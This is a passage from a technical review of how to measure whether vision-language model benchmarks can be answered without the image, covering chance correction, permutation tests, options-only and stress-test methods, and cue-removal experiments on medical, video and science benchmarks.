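The second term is the contribution of guessing. If a model scores 70% on yes-or-no questions with the images and 50%, the chance rate, without them, its corrected share is zero but its uncorrected ratio is 71%.

The averages of 70 to 80% that Asadi and colleagues report are not corrected for chance, and one of their six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. The correction can be calculated from their counts for MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question. GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, a ratio of 67%, which falls to 52% after correction. The ratio falls from 75 to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 49 to 31% for Gemini 3 Pro.

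Correcting for chance shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. It also changes the answer to whether text or images contribute more. For GPT-5.1, the text adds 23.9 points beyond chance and the images add another 21.6, so their contributions are nearly equal. For Gemini 3 Pro, the text adds 17.9 points and the images another 39.9.

### The two ratios on the same six benchmarks

Piercy and colleagues report chance, blind and full scores for Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks, so readers can compare all four measures on one model.

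| Benchmark | Blind minus chance | Full minus blind | Blind divided by full | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.3 | 46.4 | 46.5% | 30.4% |
| EgoSchema | 27.6 | 33.0 | 59.1% | 45.5% |
| LVBench | 15.4 | 43.7 | 48.0% | 26.1% |
| QBench-Video | 12.1 | 25.3 | 66.1% | 32.4% |
| Perception Test | 6.2 | 44.8 | 45.8% | 12.2% |
| Video-MME v2 | 13.9 | 41.5 | 39.1% | 25.1% |

*Calculated from the scores of Piercy and colleagues. Differences are in percentage points.*

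On EgoSchema, chance is 20.0%, blind accuracy is 47.6% and full accuracy is 80.6%. The uncorrected ratio of blind to full accuracy is 47.6/80.6, or 59%. Subtracting chance from both scores gives a corrected share of 27.6/60.6, or about 45%. On Perception Test, chance is 31.6%, blind accuracy is 37.8% and full accuracy is 82.6%. The uncorrected ratio is 46%, but the corrected share is only 6.2/51.0, or 12%, because guessing alone would produce most of the blind score.

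Perception Test and NExT-QA look equally exposed to text-only answers by the uncorrected ratio, but after the correction for chance, NExT-QA's share is two and a half times Perception Test's. QBench-Video has the highest uncorrected ratio of the six benchmarks, while EgoSchema has the highest corrected share. On average across the benchmarks, the model keeps 51% of its accuracy without the video but only 29% of its advantage over chance.

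Ye and colleagues found a wider split with a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The uncorrected ratio was 0.83 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. The corrected shares were 0.27 and 0.66. Putting the BLINK values into the formula above gives $c/F = 0.77$, so the model's score with images was only about 1.3 times the chance level, and nearly any blind run would have produced a high ratio.

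On free-form questions, where $c$ is zero, the ratio and the corrected share are the same. Ye and colleagues found that Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its free-form accuracy on ordinary training questions without the images, which random guessing can't explain.

The corrected share becomes unstable when full accuracy is near chance, because its denominator is then small. Korkut and colleagues tested four open VLMs, each with about 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about traffic accidents. These are the averages over the four models.

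| Benchmark | Chance | Blind | Full | Blind minus chance | Full minus blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 20.0 | 53.3 | 48.6 | 33.3 | −4.6 |
| VRU-Accident | 25.0 | 46.9 | 62.6 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| TrafficQA | 25.0 | 30.9 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| AccidentBench | 25.2 | 30.0 | 33.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

*Accuracy in percent and differences in points, from Korkut and colleagues.*

On AccidentBench, the models beat chance by only 8 points even with the video. The corrected share is about 60%, but a change of 2 points in either score would alter it substantially, so it is weak evidence of heavy reliance on text. It is more accurate to say that the models can hardly do the task. On TrafficQA, the blind score exceeds chance by almost the same amount, but the video adds nearly four times as many points. A low blind score can therefore occur both on a good visual test and on one that the models fail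 with or without the visual input.

On MM-AU, the models did worse with the video than without it, and the corrected share comes to 116%, which makes no sense as a share. InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy fell when the number of frames rose from 8 to 64, and fell again at 256. A model that ignored the video would score the same with and without it, so the video must have changed some answers, more often for the worse.

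Even a positive $F - B$ is a net figure, since a model can get some questions right without the video and wrong with it. Piercy and colleagues give an example from NExT-QA, a question about how a girl picks up cooked food. Gemini correctly answered "use tongs" without the video, but answered "with her hands" after watching it. Each such loss cancels out a question that the model answered correctly only with the video.

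### What the controls in Piercy and colleagues' study rule out

Piercy and colleagues ran every condition on the same questions, between 454 and 4,996 per benchmark, and changed one part of the input at a time. They used controls to test other explanations of the scores, though some of these controls test less than they seem to.

The simplest control uses five fixed rules instead of a model. One rule chooses the option that shares the most words with the question. The others choose the longest option, the shortest, the one least like the others in wording, and the one most like them. The best rule on each benchmark beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points, so some of the blind advantage is available without any knowledge of the world. This doesn't show that Gemini used the same cues. Gemini's blind score beat the best rule's by an average of 10.8 points, so these cues can't account for all of its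 advantage over chance.

Picking the best of five rules after seeing the results inflates the winning score. On Perception Test, the best rule beat chance by 4.1 points, and the standard error of a chance score is about 2 points. This is weak evidence, because the best of five worthless rules would often score a point or two above chance. On EgoSchema, the best rule beat chance by 9.7 points, more than five standard errors, which is much too large a margin for selection to explain.

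The run without the question and options rules out a bias toward certain answer letters as the source of the blind advantage, and the run with a black video rules out the unusual lack of video input.

Two further controls shuffled the options and replaced the letters with digits, and no score moved by more than 1.3 points. The model had the video in both runs, so these results show that its accuracy with video doesn't depend much on the order or labels of the options, but its blind accuracy still might. A model that had memorised "the answer to this question is C" might rely on that memory only when it had no video, in which case shuffling would lower only the blind score.

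There are other reasons to treat these two controls cautiously. Piercy and colleagues decided beforehand to count a change as negligible only if its whole 95% interval lay within 2 points of zero, and 9 of the 18 intervals did not. On Perception Test, Gemini also answered 376 of the 454 questions with numbered options by giving a letter. The scorer counted each letter as the option in the matching position, so the run was a poor test of numeric labels.

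Piercy and colleagues measured the noise in $F - B$ by resampling the videos with replacement 10,000 times, keeping each video's questions together, and recalculating the difference each time. Resampling whole videos matters because a model's answers to questions about the same video tend to be right or wrong together. On EgoSchema, with 500 questions, the 95% interval for the video's contribution runs from 28.2 to 37.8 points. On NExT-QA, which has ten times as many questions, it runs from 45.0 to 47.8.

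The same noise matters more when blind accuracy is only slightly above chance. With 454 questions, the 95% interval for blind accuracy on Perception Test is about 4.5 points either side of 37.8%. With full accuracy held fixed, the corrected share of 12% could be anywhere from about 3% to 21%. Repeating the run with the same questions doesn't narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

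### Chemistry and biology in DISSECT

*DISSECT*, published in April 2026, is a useful test of how far an uncorrected ratio can be trusted. It has 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions from Indian textbooks and exam papers for grades 9 to 12. Kukreja and colleagues report testing 18 VLMs, though their results list 17. They ran each question in five ways, including with both image and text and with text alone.

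The mean of $B/F$ was 0.37 in chemistry and 0.68 in biology, and every model had a higher ratio in biology. In chemistry, GPT-5 scored 24.3% without the images and 71.2% with them. Its biology scores were 51.2% without the images and 78.3% with them. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that chemistry is "irreducibly visual", whereas models can often answer biology questions from the text and what they already know.

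The benchmark mixes multiple-choice, numerical and short-answer questions, and Kukreja and colleagues don't report a chance level for either subject. If biology had more multiple-choice questions, guessing would raise its ratio, possibly by enough to explain the whole difference between the subjects.

Differences in question format may contribute to the gap between chemistry and biology, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. Suppose that guessing earned nothing in chemistry, so that GPT-5's ratio of 0.34 needed no correction. For its corrected share in biology to be equally low, the chance level there would have to be about 37%. Every biology question would have to be multiple-choice, with fewer than three options on average. Five of the smaller models scored below 37% on biology without images, and the weakest scored 27.4%, which would be hard to explain if random guessing earned 37%.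 If the chance level were 25% in both subjects, the correction would widen the gap, with GPT-5's share at about zero in chemistry and 49% in biology.

A better explanation is that some questions can be answered by anyone with a textbook. Kukreja and colleagues say that annotators checked every question to make sure a human would need the image, but their own examples show that the check failed at least sometimes. "Which chamber receives deoxygenated blood from the body?" can be answered without a diagram. Another biology item has three parts, and only the one about what happens to "part B" requires the picture. The other two are about the hormone responsible for ovulation and the role of the corpus luteum.

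Chemistry questions can have this problem too. One sample item asks for the concentration of tin ions left after electrolysis. The text gives the volume, concentration, current and time, so a student could calculate the answer without the diagram. Kukreja and colleagues recognise this but expect the ratio for such a question to be about 0. By their formula it should be about 1, since a model would do equally well with and without the image.

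Nobody knows how many of the 12,000 questions are like this, so nobody can yet say how much of the gap between 0.37 and 0.68 comes from textbook knowledge, how much from guessing and how much from cues in the wording. Specialists could estimate the share from textbook knowledge by answering a random sample from the text alone. Reporting the multiple-choice questions separately, with their own chance level, would show how much comes from guessing. Until then, the results support the claim that models can answer more of this biology set than of this chemistry set without images, but not the broader claim that chemistry as a subject depends more on vision.

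### Items on which the image makes no difference

A benchmark average doesn't show which questions models can answer from text. Degtiarev and colleagues counted the questions in MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had tried to keep only questions that need the image, on which accuracy is the same with and without the image. They showed why this raw count is misleading.

On 303 of the 1,500 questions (20.2%), the same share of the three models answered correctly with the image as without it. With three models, the share for any question can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

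Many such ties would occur even if blind answers had nothing to do with the questions. With a single model that scores 60% with images and 30% without, a tie means being right both times or wrong both times. If the two results were unrelated, ties would occur on $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 46\%$ of questions. For three models, the expected share is

$$\sum_{v \in \{0,\,1/3,\,2/3,\,1\}} P(\text{full} = v)\,P(\text{blind} = v).$$

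Degtiarev and colleagues estimated it with a permutation test, which works as follows:

1. Keep the results with images as they are.
2. Shuffle the blind results among the questions, moving all three models' results for a question together. Each model keeps its overall blind accuracy, and the models still tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.
3. Count the ties again.
4. Repeat the shuffle 999 times and compare the real count with the shuffled ones.

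The shuffled data had ties on 17.0% of questions on average, so the real data had an excess of 3.2 points. No shuffle produced as many ties as the real data, which gives $p = (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.001$, the smallest value possible with 999 shuffles. Comparing against shuffled data also makes the result depend much less on which models are included. Leaving out one model at a time moved the raw share of ties to between 25.5 and 34.4%, mainly because two models have fewer possible scores and so tie more often, but the excess varied by less than 5 points.

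The excess of a blind score over chance, even when it is real, does not equal the number of questions that can be answered from the text alone. On 164 of the 303 tied questions, all three models were wrong both with and without the image, possibly because the questions are very hard or the answer key is wrong. All three were right both times on only 26, and some of those may be lucky guesses, since three models guessing independently would all be right on about 23 of 1,500 questions. On the other 113, one or two models were right in each run, though not necessarily the same ones.

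Difficulty alone can create an excess. If some questions are too hard for these models with or without the image, failures in the two conditions will fall on the same questions more often than the shuffle predicts. The test therefore shows that full and blind results are related question by question, but not that text-only answers are the reason.

This affects how to read the breakdown by subject. Ties exceeded the expected rate by 7.5 points in science and technology and 6.6 in mathematics, but were slightly less common than expected in coarse perception. Degtiarev and colleagues suggest that knowledge can replace the image in the first two subjects, but note that only a review of the questions could confirm it. Two of the three models are small open ones, however, and may have found the mathematics too hard. Within each subject, separating the ties in which every model failed from those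 in which every model succeeded would help to decide between these explanations.

Counting the questions that do need the image is no easier, because the result depends on the criterion. In MMStar, all three models answer 22.5% of the questions correctly with the image and none does without it. The share rises to 54.8% if the criterion is that at least two models are correct with the image and at most one without it. The method also failed on HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions whose makers had labelled which ones depend on the image. Ranking the questions by how much the image helped the models reproduced those labels no better than chance.

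Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck but not of difficulty. In the blind test by Guo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on every attempt. One question asked on which side a puck had passed a player. The model correctly guessed left without the image, but answered wrong all three times when it could see the play. A rule that flags every task solved at least once without the image would therefore flag mostly lucky guesses.

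### Matching the measure to the claim

| Claim | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Models can answer some of this benchmark from text | $B - c$, with an interval | A wrong chance level, or refusals that lower $B$ |
| The image improves this model's answers | $F - B$ on the same items, with a paired interval | Refusals that inflate the difference |
| Much of this model's success survives without the image | $(B - c)/(F - c)$ | Full accuracy close to chance |
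| One benchmark depends more on images than another | The corrected share for the same models, with both differences | Different chance levels hidden by $B/F$ |
| This particular item can be answered from text | Repeated blind runs with reordered options | Lucky guesses and memorised answers |

*Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) shows how much refusals and other unusable replies can inflate $F - B$. Its questions come in pairs with identical text but different images, and the correct choice is A for one image and B for the other. A model that always gives the same valid answer to the same text therefore scores exactly 50% without the images. GPT-4o scored 65.6 points higher with the images than without them, but only because none of its blind replies was a valid A or B. If its blind score had been 50%, the gap would have been about 16 points.

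Comparisons between small and large models need blind accuracy as well as a ratio. On *DISSECT*'s chemistry questions, blind accuracy rose from 15.3% for the smallest InternVL3 model to 21.1% for the largest, while $B/F$ fell from 0.46 to 0.34. The larger model could answer more questions from text, but text accounted for a smaller part of its score because accuracy with the images rose by a larger factor.

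None of the measures shows how a model learned to use images. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM on geometry problems in which a plain grey picture replaced every diagram. Before this training, the model's test accuracy was 10.7 points higher with the real diagrams than with no image. Afterwards, it was 20.0 points higher. A larger $F - B$ is good evidence that the image matters more to the answers at test time, but showing that visual training caused the improvement requires a comparison with a model trained without the images.

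## Finding the wording that gives the answer away

A high blind score shows that the text helps the model, but not which part of the text. The cause could be a badly written distractor, a fact that any specialist knows, or a pattern across the whole benchmark. To attribute the score to a particular cue, a tester has to find which part of the text contains the information, identify features that separate correct answers from distractors, then change one of those features and run the model again.

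### What the options alone can reveal

An options-only test is a good start because it rules out the question as the source of the cues. Balepur and colleagues ran 12 such tests in 2024, and language models beat the most-common-letter baseline in 11 of them. The prompts included between 5 and 25 solved examples, so the models may have learned some of the cues from the prompt.

The researchers found little sign of memorisation, which left comparisons between options and guesses at the missing question. To test for comparisons, they converted the models' true-or-false judgements of single options into a score comparable with four-way accuracy. If $T$ is the set of options that the model calls true, then

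$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1/|T| & \text{if } T \text{ contains the key} \\ 0 & \text{if } T \text{ contains only distractors} \\ 1/4 & \text{if } T \text{ is empty.} \end{cases}$$

If a model judges each option separately and accepts two, one of them the key, it scores 0.5, the average score from guessing between them. On HellaSwag, LLaMA-2 scored lower when it judged options separately than when it saw them all together, so it probably used comparisons between options. Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher when they judged options separately, so cues within single options could explain their results. The explanation can therefore differ between models on the same benchmark.

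The researchers told each model to infer the missing question from the answer options, write it out, and then answer it. This worked about as well as asking directly for a letter, and three of the four models did better with it on HellaSwag. Guessing the question can therefore work, but the experiment doesn't show that models do it when asked only for a letter.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, combines the two requests. The model picks an answer from the options and then guesses the original question. A second model checks whether the guess means the same as the original, or is close enough that someone who could answer one could probably answer the other. This helps a tester decide what to fix, since changing the options' style won't help if their content reveals the question. However, the model guesses the question after choosing an answer,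 so it may have chosen for some other reason and made up a question to fit.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) uses a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step before giving the letter of its answer. The reasoning can suggest cues to check, but it is weak evidence of what determined the answer. Asadi and colleagues found that models given no image often didn't mention a shortcut and instead described an image in which their chosen answer would be correct.

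A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when given it. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but have different correct answers. A model that ignores the question can't beat 50% on such pairs, however revealing the options are.

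They built the pairs from existing benchmarks by finding two questions where the correct answer to each had nearly the same meaning as a wrong option in the other. This gave 820 questions. They then ranked 12 language models by accuracy on the original benchmarks and on the pairs, including the questions in the prompts both times. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's τ of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of examples in the prompt. Ranking 12 models involves 66 comparisons between two models, so the two rankings differed on only about 4 or 3 of them, respectively.

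This is good evidence that no model ranked where it did mainly because of options-only shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that the models didn't use such shortcuts, because the ranking would also stay the same if every model gained about equally from them. The models were text-only and date from 2024 or earlier, but the same caution applies to VLMs, since answering correctly without the image doesn't prove that a model ignores the image when it is there.

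### Counting suspicious features

Some cues are easy to find by counting. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) reports two of them, length and word choice, in the first draft of its text-only test. The correct answer was the single longest option in over 55% of questions, compared with 25% expected by chance. Correct answers averaged 86.6 characters and wrong ones 69.8. The word "always" appeared 49 times, only in wrong answers, and "may" appeared 13 times, only in correct ones.

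The makers lengthened 136 distractors, which reduced the share of questions whose correct answer was the longest option to 43.2%. Always choosing the longest option would still score 43% on a test where guessing scores 25%, although, as the makers argue, it would now be wrong more often than right. Other absolute words also remained, and options containing them were still always wrong.

*EgoTools* (2026), a benchmark of videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, has a length check for each item. It compares the length of the key, $L$, with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the lengths of the seven distractors:

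$$z = \frac{L - \mu}{\sigma}$$

After repairs, $z$ averaged about −0.15 and stayed between −1.5 and 1.5 for every item. The average near zero means that keys are not generally longer than distractors. The limit for single items is loose, since a key 1.5 standard deviations above the mean can still be the longest of the eight options.

A VLM may not follow a cue even when counting shows that the cue exists. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) looked for a preference for long options inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It used 200 items from a dataset of bird photographs, each with a short correct option and a long wrong one, and estimated the model's answer at each layer by decoding that layer's output as if it came from the last layer. The early layers had almost no preference. From layer 14 onwards, the model favoured the long wrong option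 on average, and in the median item its answer stopped changing at layer 24. The preference therefore develops within the network and isn't just a result of how the model outputs a letter. But because the items deliberately made the long option wrong, the experiment doesn't show how often length decides an answer on an ordinary benchmark.

### Training a model to find the patterns

A tester can only count cues that someone has thought of. Another approach is to train a text-only model on the benchmark and see how much it learns. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a method called the Test-set Stress-Test, which works as follows:

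1. Divide the test questions at random into five groups.
2. Fine-tune a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers from four of the groups.
3. Give the model the questions and options of the remaining group, and record the probability it assigns to each key.
4. Start again from the original model with a different group held out, until every question has had a turn.

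The probability that the trained model gives to the key of question $x$ is its bias score, $s(x)$. Because the model never trains on $x$ itself, a high score means that it could answer from prior knowledge or from patterns in the other questions. To separate these, the researchers subtract the probability from the same model before training:

$$\Delta s(x) = s(x) - s_{\text{before}}(x)$$

If the model gives the key a probability of 0.8 both before and after training, $s(x)$ is high but $\Delta s(x)$ is zero, so the high score does not come from training on the rest of the test.

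| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

*Average scores of Qwen2-7B without images, in percent, from Brown and colleagues. Changes come from unrounded scores.*

Both benchmarks with large gains use questions generated from templates. VSI-Bench's questions are about the number, size and position of objects in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench's are similar but use still images. Some VSI-Bench questions require a numerical answer, but the score on the multiple-choice questions alone still rose by 13.6 points, from 25.5% to 39.1%. A normal blind test would not have shown the difference between these questions and MMStar's, because the untrained model scored about 25% on both.

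The result was the opposite on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions. Training barely changed the score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues conclude that success there comes mostly from knowledge acquired in pretraining. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. The model had less to learn from, with only about 680 training questions per round for MMMU compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench. The scoring method also matters. The change is −0.7 when scored by the probability given to the correct answer, but +5.4 when scored by whether the most likely option is correct. GPT-4o could also have seen MMMU questions during its training, and the result would look the same as if it had used general knowledge.

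To identify the patterns, the researchers also trained a random forest, a simpler model that combines many decision trees, on features such as the type of object in the question. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, nearly all of its success came from the average size of each type of object. Dishwashers averaged 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. In CV-Bench, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involved them, and bookcases were never the closer object in the 42 that involved them. The pattern with books is specific to CV-Bench, but many people know roughly how big a dishwasher is, so a cue found by training can still be ordinary knowledge.

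Splitting the questions at random can exaggerate the result, because questions about the same room may end up in both the training and the held-out data. When the researchers kept all questions about a room together, the random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so it depended little on this overlap. The researchers also warn against features calculated from the held-out question's own answer. A simple way to check for this is to shuffle the held-out answers, which should leave every feature unchanged.

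The scores for single questions are less reliable than the averages. When LLaMA-3-8B replaced Qwen2-7B, about 60% of the 1,000 questions with the highest $\Delta s(x)$ stayed in that group. The random forest and the language model shared only about 19 of their 200 highest-ranked questions, though part of this disagreement may be because they use different scores. A high score is a reason to review a question but doesn't prove that the question is flawed.

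### What a trained model can and cannot show

Asadi and colleagues trained their text-only model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 100,000 of the roughly 696,000 four-option chest X-ray questions in the ReXVQA benchmark. On the held-out test, it outperformed the radiologists by more than 10% on average and beat every frontier VLM in the comparison. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

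This is strong evidence that a model can score high on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray. But the model was trained on 100,000 questions and answers in the benchmark's style, so its lead over the radiologists is not evidence that it has more medical knowledge. The experiment also does not identify which cues in the text the model used. Training more copies on the options alone, or on the question alone, would at least show where in the text those cues are.

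A trained model shows what someone could exploit after seeing many of the benchmark's answers. A VLM that has never trained on similar questions has had no chance to learn that books are usually the closer object, so that pattern may not have affected its score. Conversely, a large VLM may use knowledge that a small trained model lacks.

VLMs can still pick up these patterns without training on the test. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions about other rooms, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score with video rose by 20.4 points, to 57.1%, and its score without video rose by 18.8 points, to 44.7%. Anyone who saw only the score with video might credit the whole gain to better spatial understanding.

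*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 7,706 medical questions from six datasets. Given only the options, Qwen3.5-4B scored 27.6% without further training and 38.1% after training on other questions' options and answers, where chance is 22.1%. The margin over chance roughly tripled, but the comparison isn't exact, because the trained version was tested on about half of the questions and also received the dataset's name and facts such as which option was longest. The trained version's accuracy ranged from 57.8% on MedThinkVQA to 26.5% on MedXpertQA-MM, both with a chance level of 20%.

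### Changing one cue and running the model again

Wang and colleagues first measured how well untrained models could answer using each part of the input. To test whether the models use a cue, they then removed it from real questions and compared the answers.

| Input | Accuracy | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63 | 40.5 |
| Question and options | 53.96 | 31.8 |
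| Image and options | 43.84 | 21.7 |
| Options only | 29.71 | 7.6 |

*Average accuracy of 13 open-model configurations in percent, from Wang and colleagues. The last column uses a chance level of 22.13%.*

The models kept 79% of their advantage over chance without the image, but only 19% when given just the answer options. With the full input, the results listed for individual open models average about 10 points lower than the headline figures, perhaps because the headline figures count a model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately. These models kept almost the same share of their advantage over chance without the image, about 80%.

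Much of the text-only accuracy may come from legitimate medical reasoning, because many of the questions include a patient's history that a doctor could often use to narrow down the diagnosis. The researchers therefore don't treat a suspicious phrase as a shortcut just because a screening program finds it. The evidence is stronger if a model can answer from the text alone, and stronger still if removing the phrase changes the answers. Experts then judge whether the edited question is still medically sound.

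For questions in which the key was the longest option, the procedure was:

1. Find questions in which the key is longer than every distractor.
2. Have GPT-5.4 rewrite one or two distractors so that at least one is five or more characters longer than the key. The question, image, key and order of the options stay the same.
3. Reject the edit if it changes the medical meaning of a distractor, makes it correct, or duplicates another option. GPT-5.4 may also reply that no safe edit is possible.
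4. Run each model 20 times on the original question and 20 times on the edited one.
5. Compare the accuracy, and count how often the models choose the edited distractors and the untouched ones.

Of the 375 questions sent to GPT-5.4, 306 yielded acceptable pairs. An edit could spell out an abbreviation, for example, but could not pad an option with a phrase such as "based on the image".

The researchers used similar procedures for two other cues. The first was absolute wording, such as "always", "only" or "all of the above", which can make a distractor easy to reject. The second was wording about place, direction or procedure that appeared only in the key. For the second cue, GPT-5.4 could give distractors a similar form, for example changing "oral acyclovir" to "oral-acyclovir therapy", and could sometimes reword the key too.

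| Cue removed | Pairs | Accuracy | Choice of edited distractors | Choice of untouched distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key is the longest option | 306 | −6.58 | +9.47 | −2.87 |
| Absolute wording in distractors | 101 | −3.50 | +4.07 | −1.46 |
| Spatial or similar wording in the key | 101 | −4.77 | +2.63 | −0.69 |

*Average changes across 17 model configurations, in percentage points, from Wang and colleagues. The models received the full input. The last two figures for spatial wording come from 46 pairs in which only distractors changed.*

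After the edits, the models chose the lengthened distractors more often and the other distractors less often. This shift is more informative than the drop in accuracy, because if the edits had only made the questions more confusing, wrong answers should have spread across all the distractors.

However, a longer distractor may also attract the model because it is more detailed. As a check, the researchers shortened the key and left the distractors alone, this time giving the models only the options. The models chose the key 6.79 points less often. In the 71 pairs where the key was no longer the longest option, they chose the longest distractor 4.82 points more often. In 21 pairs where the text had not changed, the difference was only −0.27 points. Shortening the key can also remove detail, so this test does not fully separate length from detail. But lengthening distractors and shortening the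 key gave similar results, so a few clumsy rewrites are unlikely to explain the effect.

The evidence on the other two cues is weaker. For absolute wording, the 95% interval for the drop clearly excluded zero in only three of the 17 configurations, although the interval for the average drop did too. For spatial wording, more than half of the pairs also changed something other than the distractors, so the 4.77 points can't be attributed to the distractors alone. In the 46 cleaner pairs, seven edits had made a distractor the longest option. Length doesn't fully explain the result, because without those seven, the edited distractors still gained 2.70 points more than the untouched ones.

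Medical experts reviewed 150 of the edits across the three cues. They judged 142 valid and had minor concerns about the other 8, so the drops are unlikely to have come mainly from distractors that had accidentally become correct. They also judged that 91 edits fully reduced the cue and 57 partly reduced it.

### How much of the score the cues explain

These drops apply only to questions the researchers selected because a cue pointed to the correct answer. The three sets contain at most 508 of the 7,706 questions, so repairing those questions would lower overall accuracy by roughly 0.4 points. The text-only scores were 31.8 points above chance, and most of that advantage must come from medical knowledge, cues the researchers didn't repair, or memorised questions.

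A preference for long options can also lower a model's score. In MedThinkVQA, the correct answer was the single longest option in 38.5% of questions, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. In the medical part of MMMU, it was the longest in only 15.1%, against 26% by chance. Across all six datasets, the figure was 21.6%, close to chance. The same preference would therefore raise scores on MedThinkVQA and lower them on the medical part of MMMU, and an average over the datasets could hide both effects.

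Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such cues affect comparisons between models, although *FormationEval* argues that they don't, because every model has the same opportunity to use them. Removing the length cue lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.8 points, which is within the range of chance, but lowered Qwen3.5-2B's by 10.7 and MedGemma-27B's by 9.3. A benchmark with many long correct answers would therefore raise some models' scores more than others'.

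### A repaired item

Wording inside the image can give the answer away too. Wang and colleagues found 65 questions in which printed text in the image revealed or strongly suggested the key. In one repaired item from MedThinkVQA, a 14-year-old girl has had pain in the lower left of her abdomen for 24 hours. The question asks for the most likely diagnosis. In plain words, the options are:

- A (the key): a twisted left fallopian tube, with the ovary unaffected
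- B: inflammation of one of the small fatty pouches on the outside of the colon
- C: appendicitis, with a note in parentheses that this applies to disease on the right side
- D: an ovary and fallopian tube that have twisted together
- E: inflammation of the colon

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Label in the image | "Left fallopian tube" | Removed |
| Arrows showing the location | Present | Removed with the label |
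| Question and options | As above | Unchanged |

Before the repair, Qwen3-VL was given the image and options without the question. It mentioned the label in its reasoning but chose D, so a model can notice a cue without benefiting from it. The researchers don't report how any model answered the repaired version, and removing the arrows may have made the image harder to read even for a model that was using it properly.

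The repair also leaves two cues in the text. Only option A names the left side, where the girl has her pain, and option C mentions right-sided disease, which practically rules it out. An editor could delete the parenthesis from C, but removing the match between the pain and the left fallopian tube would change what the question tests, because that match is part of the medical content.

Details in the patient's history can also influence a model's answer. When Wang and colleagues added the sentence "The patient self-identifies as Black" to a question about a lung disease, GPT-5.4-mini switched from the correct answer to sarcoidosis and cited the patient's race as a reason. They chose this example because the effect was so clear. In a broader test, they removed or generalised social details, such as occupation or housing, in 302 questions that didn't need them. Accuracy fell by an average of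 1.29 points for the Qwen3.5 models and changed by less than 0.3 points for the other three model families.

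## Why plausible scientific distractors attract the model

An editor can shorten a correct answer that is too long or delete a remark that rules out a distractor. Some scientific benchmarks have fewer of these flaws because their distractors are real captions that researchers wrote for other figures. But models can strongly favour one of these distractors without the figure, and still choose it even when the figure contradicts it.

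### Matching a picture to its caption

The SciFIBench, MMSci and MAC benchmarks test whether a model can match a scientific picture to a text. A typical question is "Which caption best matches the image?" This question fits any item, so it can't make one option more likely than another. A blind test of such a benchmark is therefore almost the same as an options-only test. Any preference the model shows must come from the options, including their letters and order.

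Subject knowledge also helps less in caption matching than in an ordinary exam question, where a model can often use it to reject wrong answers. In caption matching, a distractor may be a true statement from a published paper that is wrong only because it belongs to a different picture. Subject knowledge may then make the model more likely to choose the distractor, because the statement is true.

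### How the benchmarks choose their distractors

Roberts, Han and colleagues (2024), in *SciFIBench*, built their questions from figures and captions in preprints. Half of the 2,000 items show a figure and offer five captions, so chance is 20%. They chose the distractors as follows:

1. Use CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings, to represent each figure and its caption as one point.
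2. For each figure, find the pairs of figure and caption whose points are nearest.
3. Drop pairs that are almost identical, since their captions might also be correct.
4. Use the captions of the nearest remaining pairs as distractors.
5. Take the hardest questions and have people check that an expert could find a single correct answer.

They then gave preference to questions that leading models of the time had answered incorrectly.

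The nearest pairs can come from the same paper, where a series of figures may show one experiment under different settings. These distractors are much harder than random ones. On the computer science questions, GPT-4o scored 99.6% with captions drawn at random and 75.4% with the nearest ones. Part of that drop comes from selecting questions that similar models had failed.

*MMSci* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses *Nature Communications* articles from 72 fields and takes each question's distractors from the same article as the correct answer. For a question about a whole figure, the four options are the main captions of figures in that article. For a question about one panel, the options are captions of panels in the same figure. The options therefore share a subject and usually a vocabulary.

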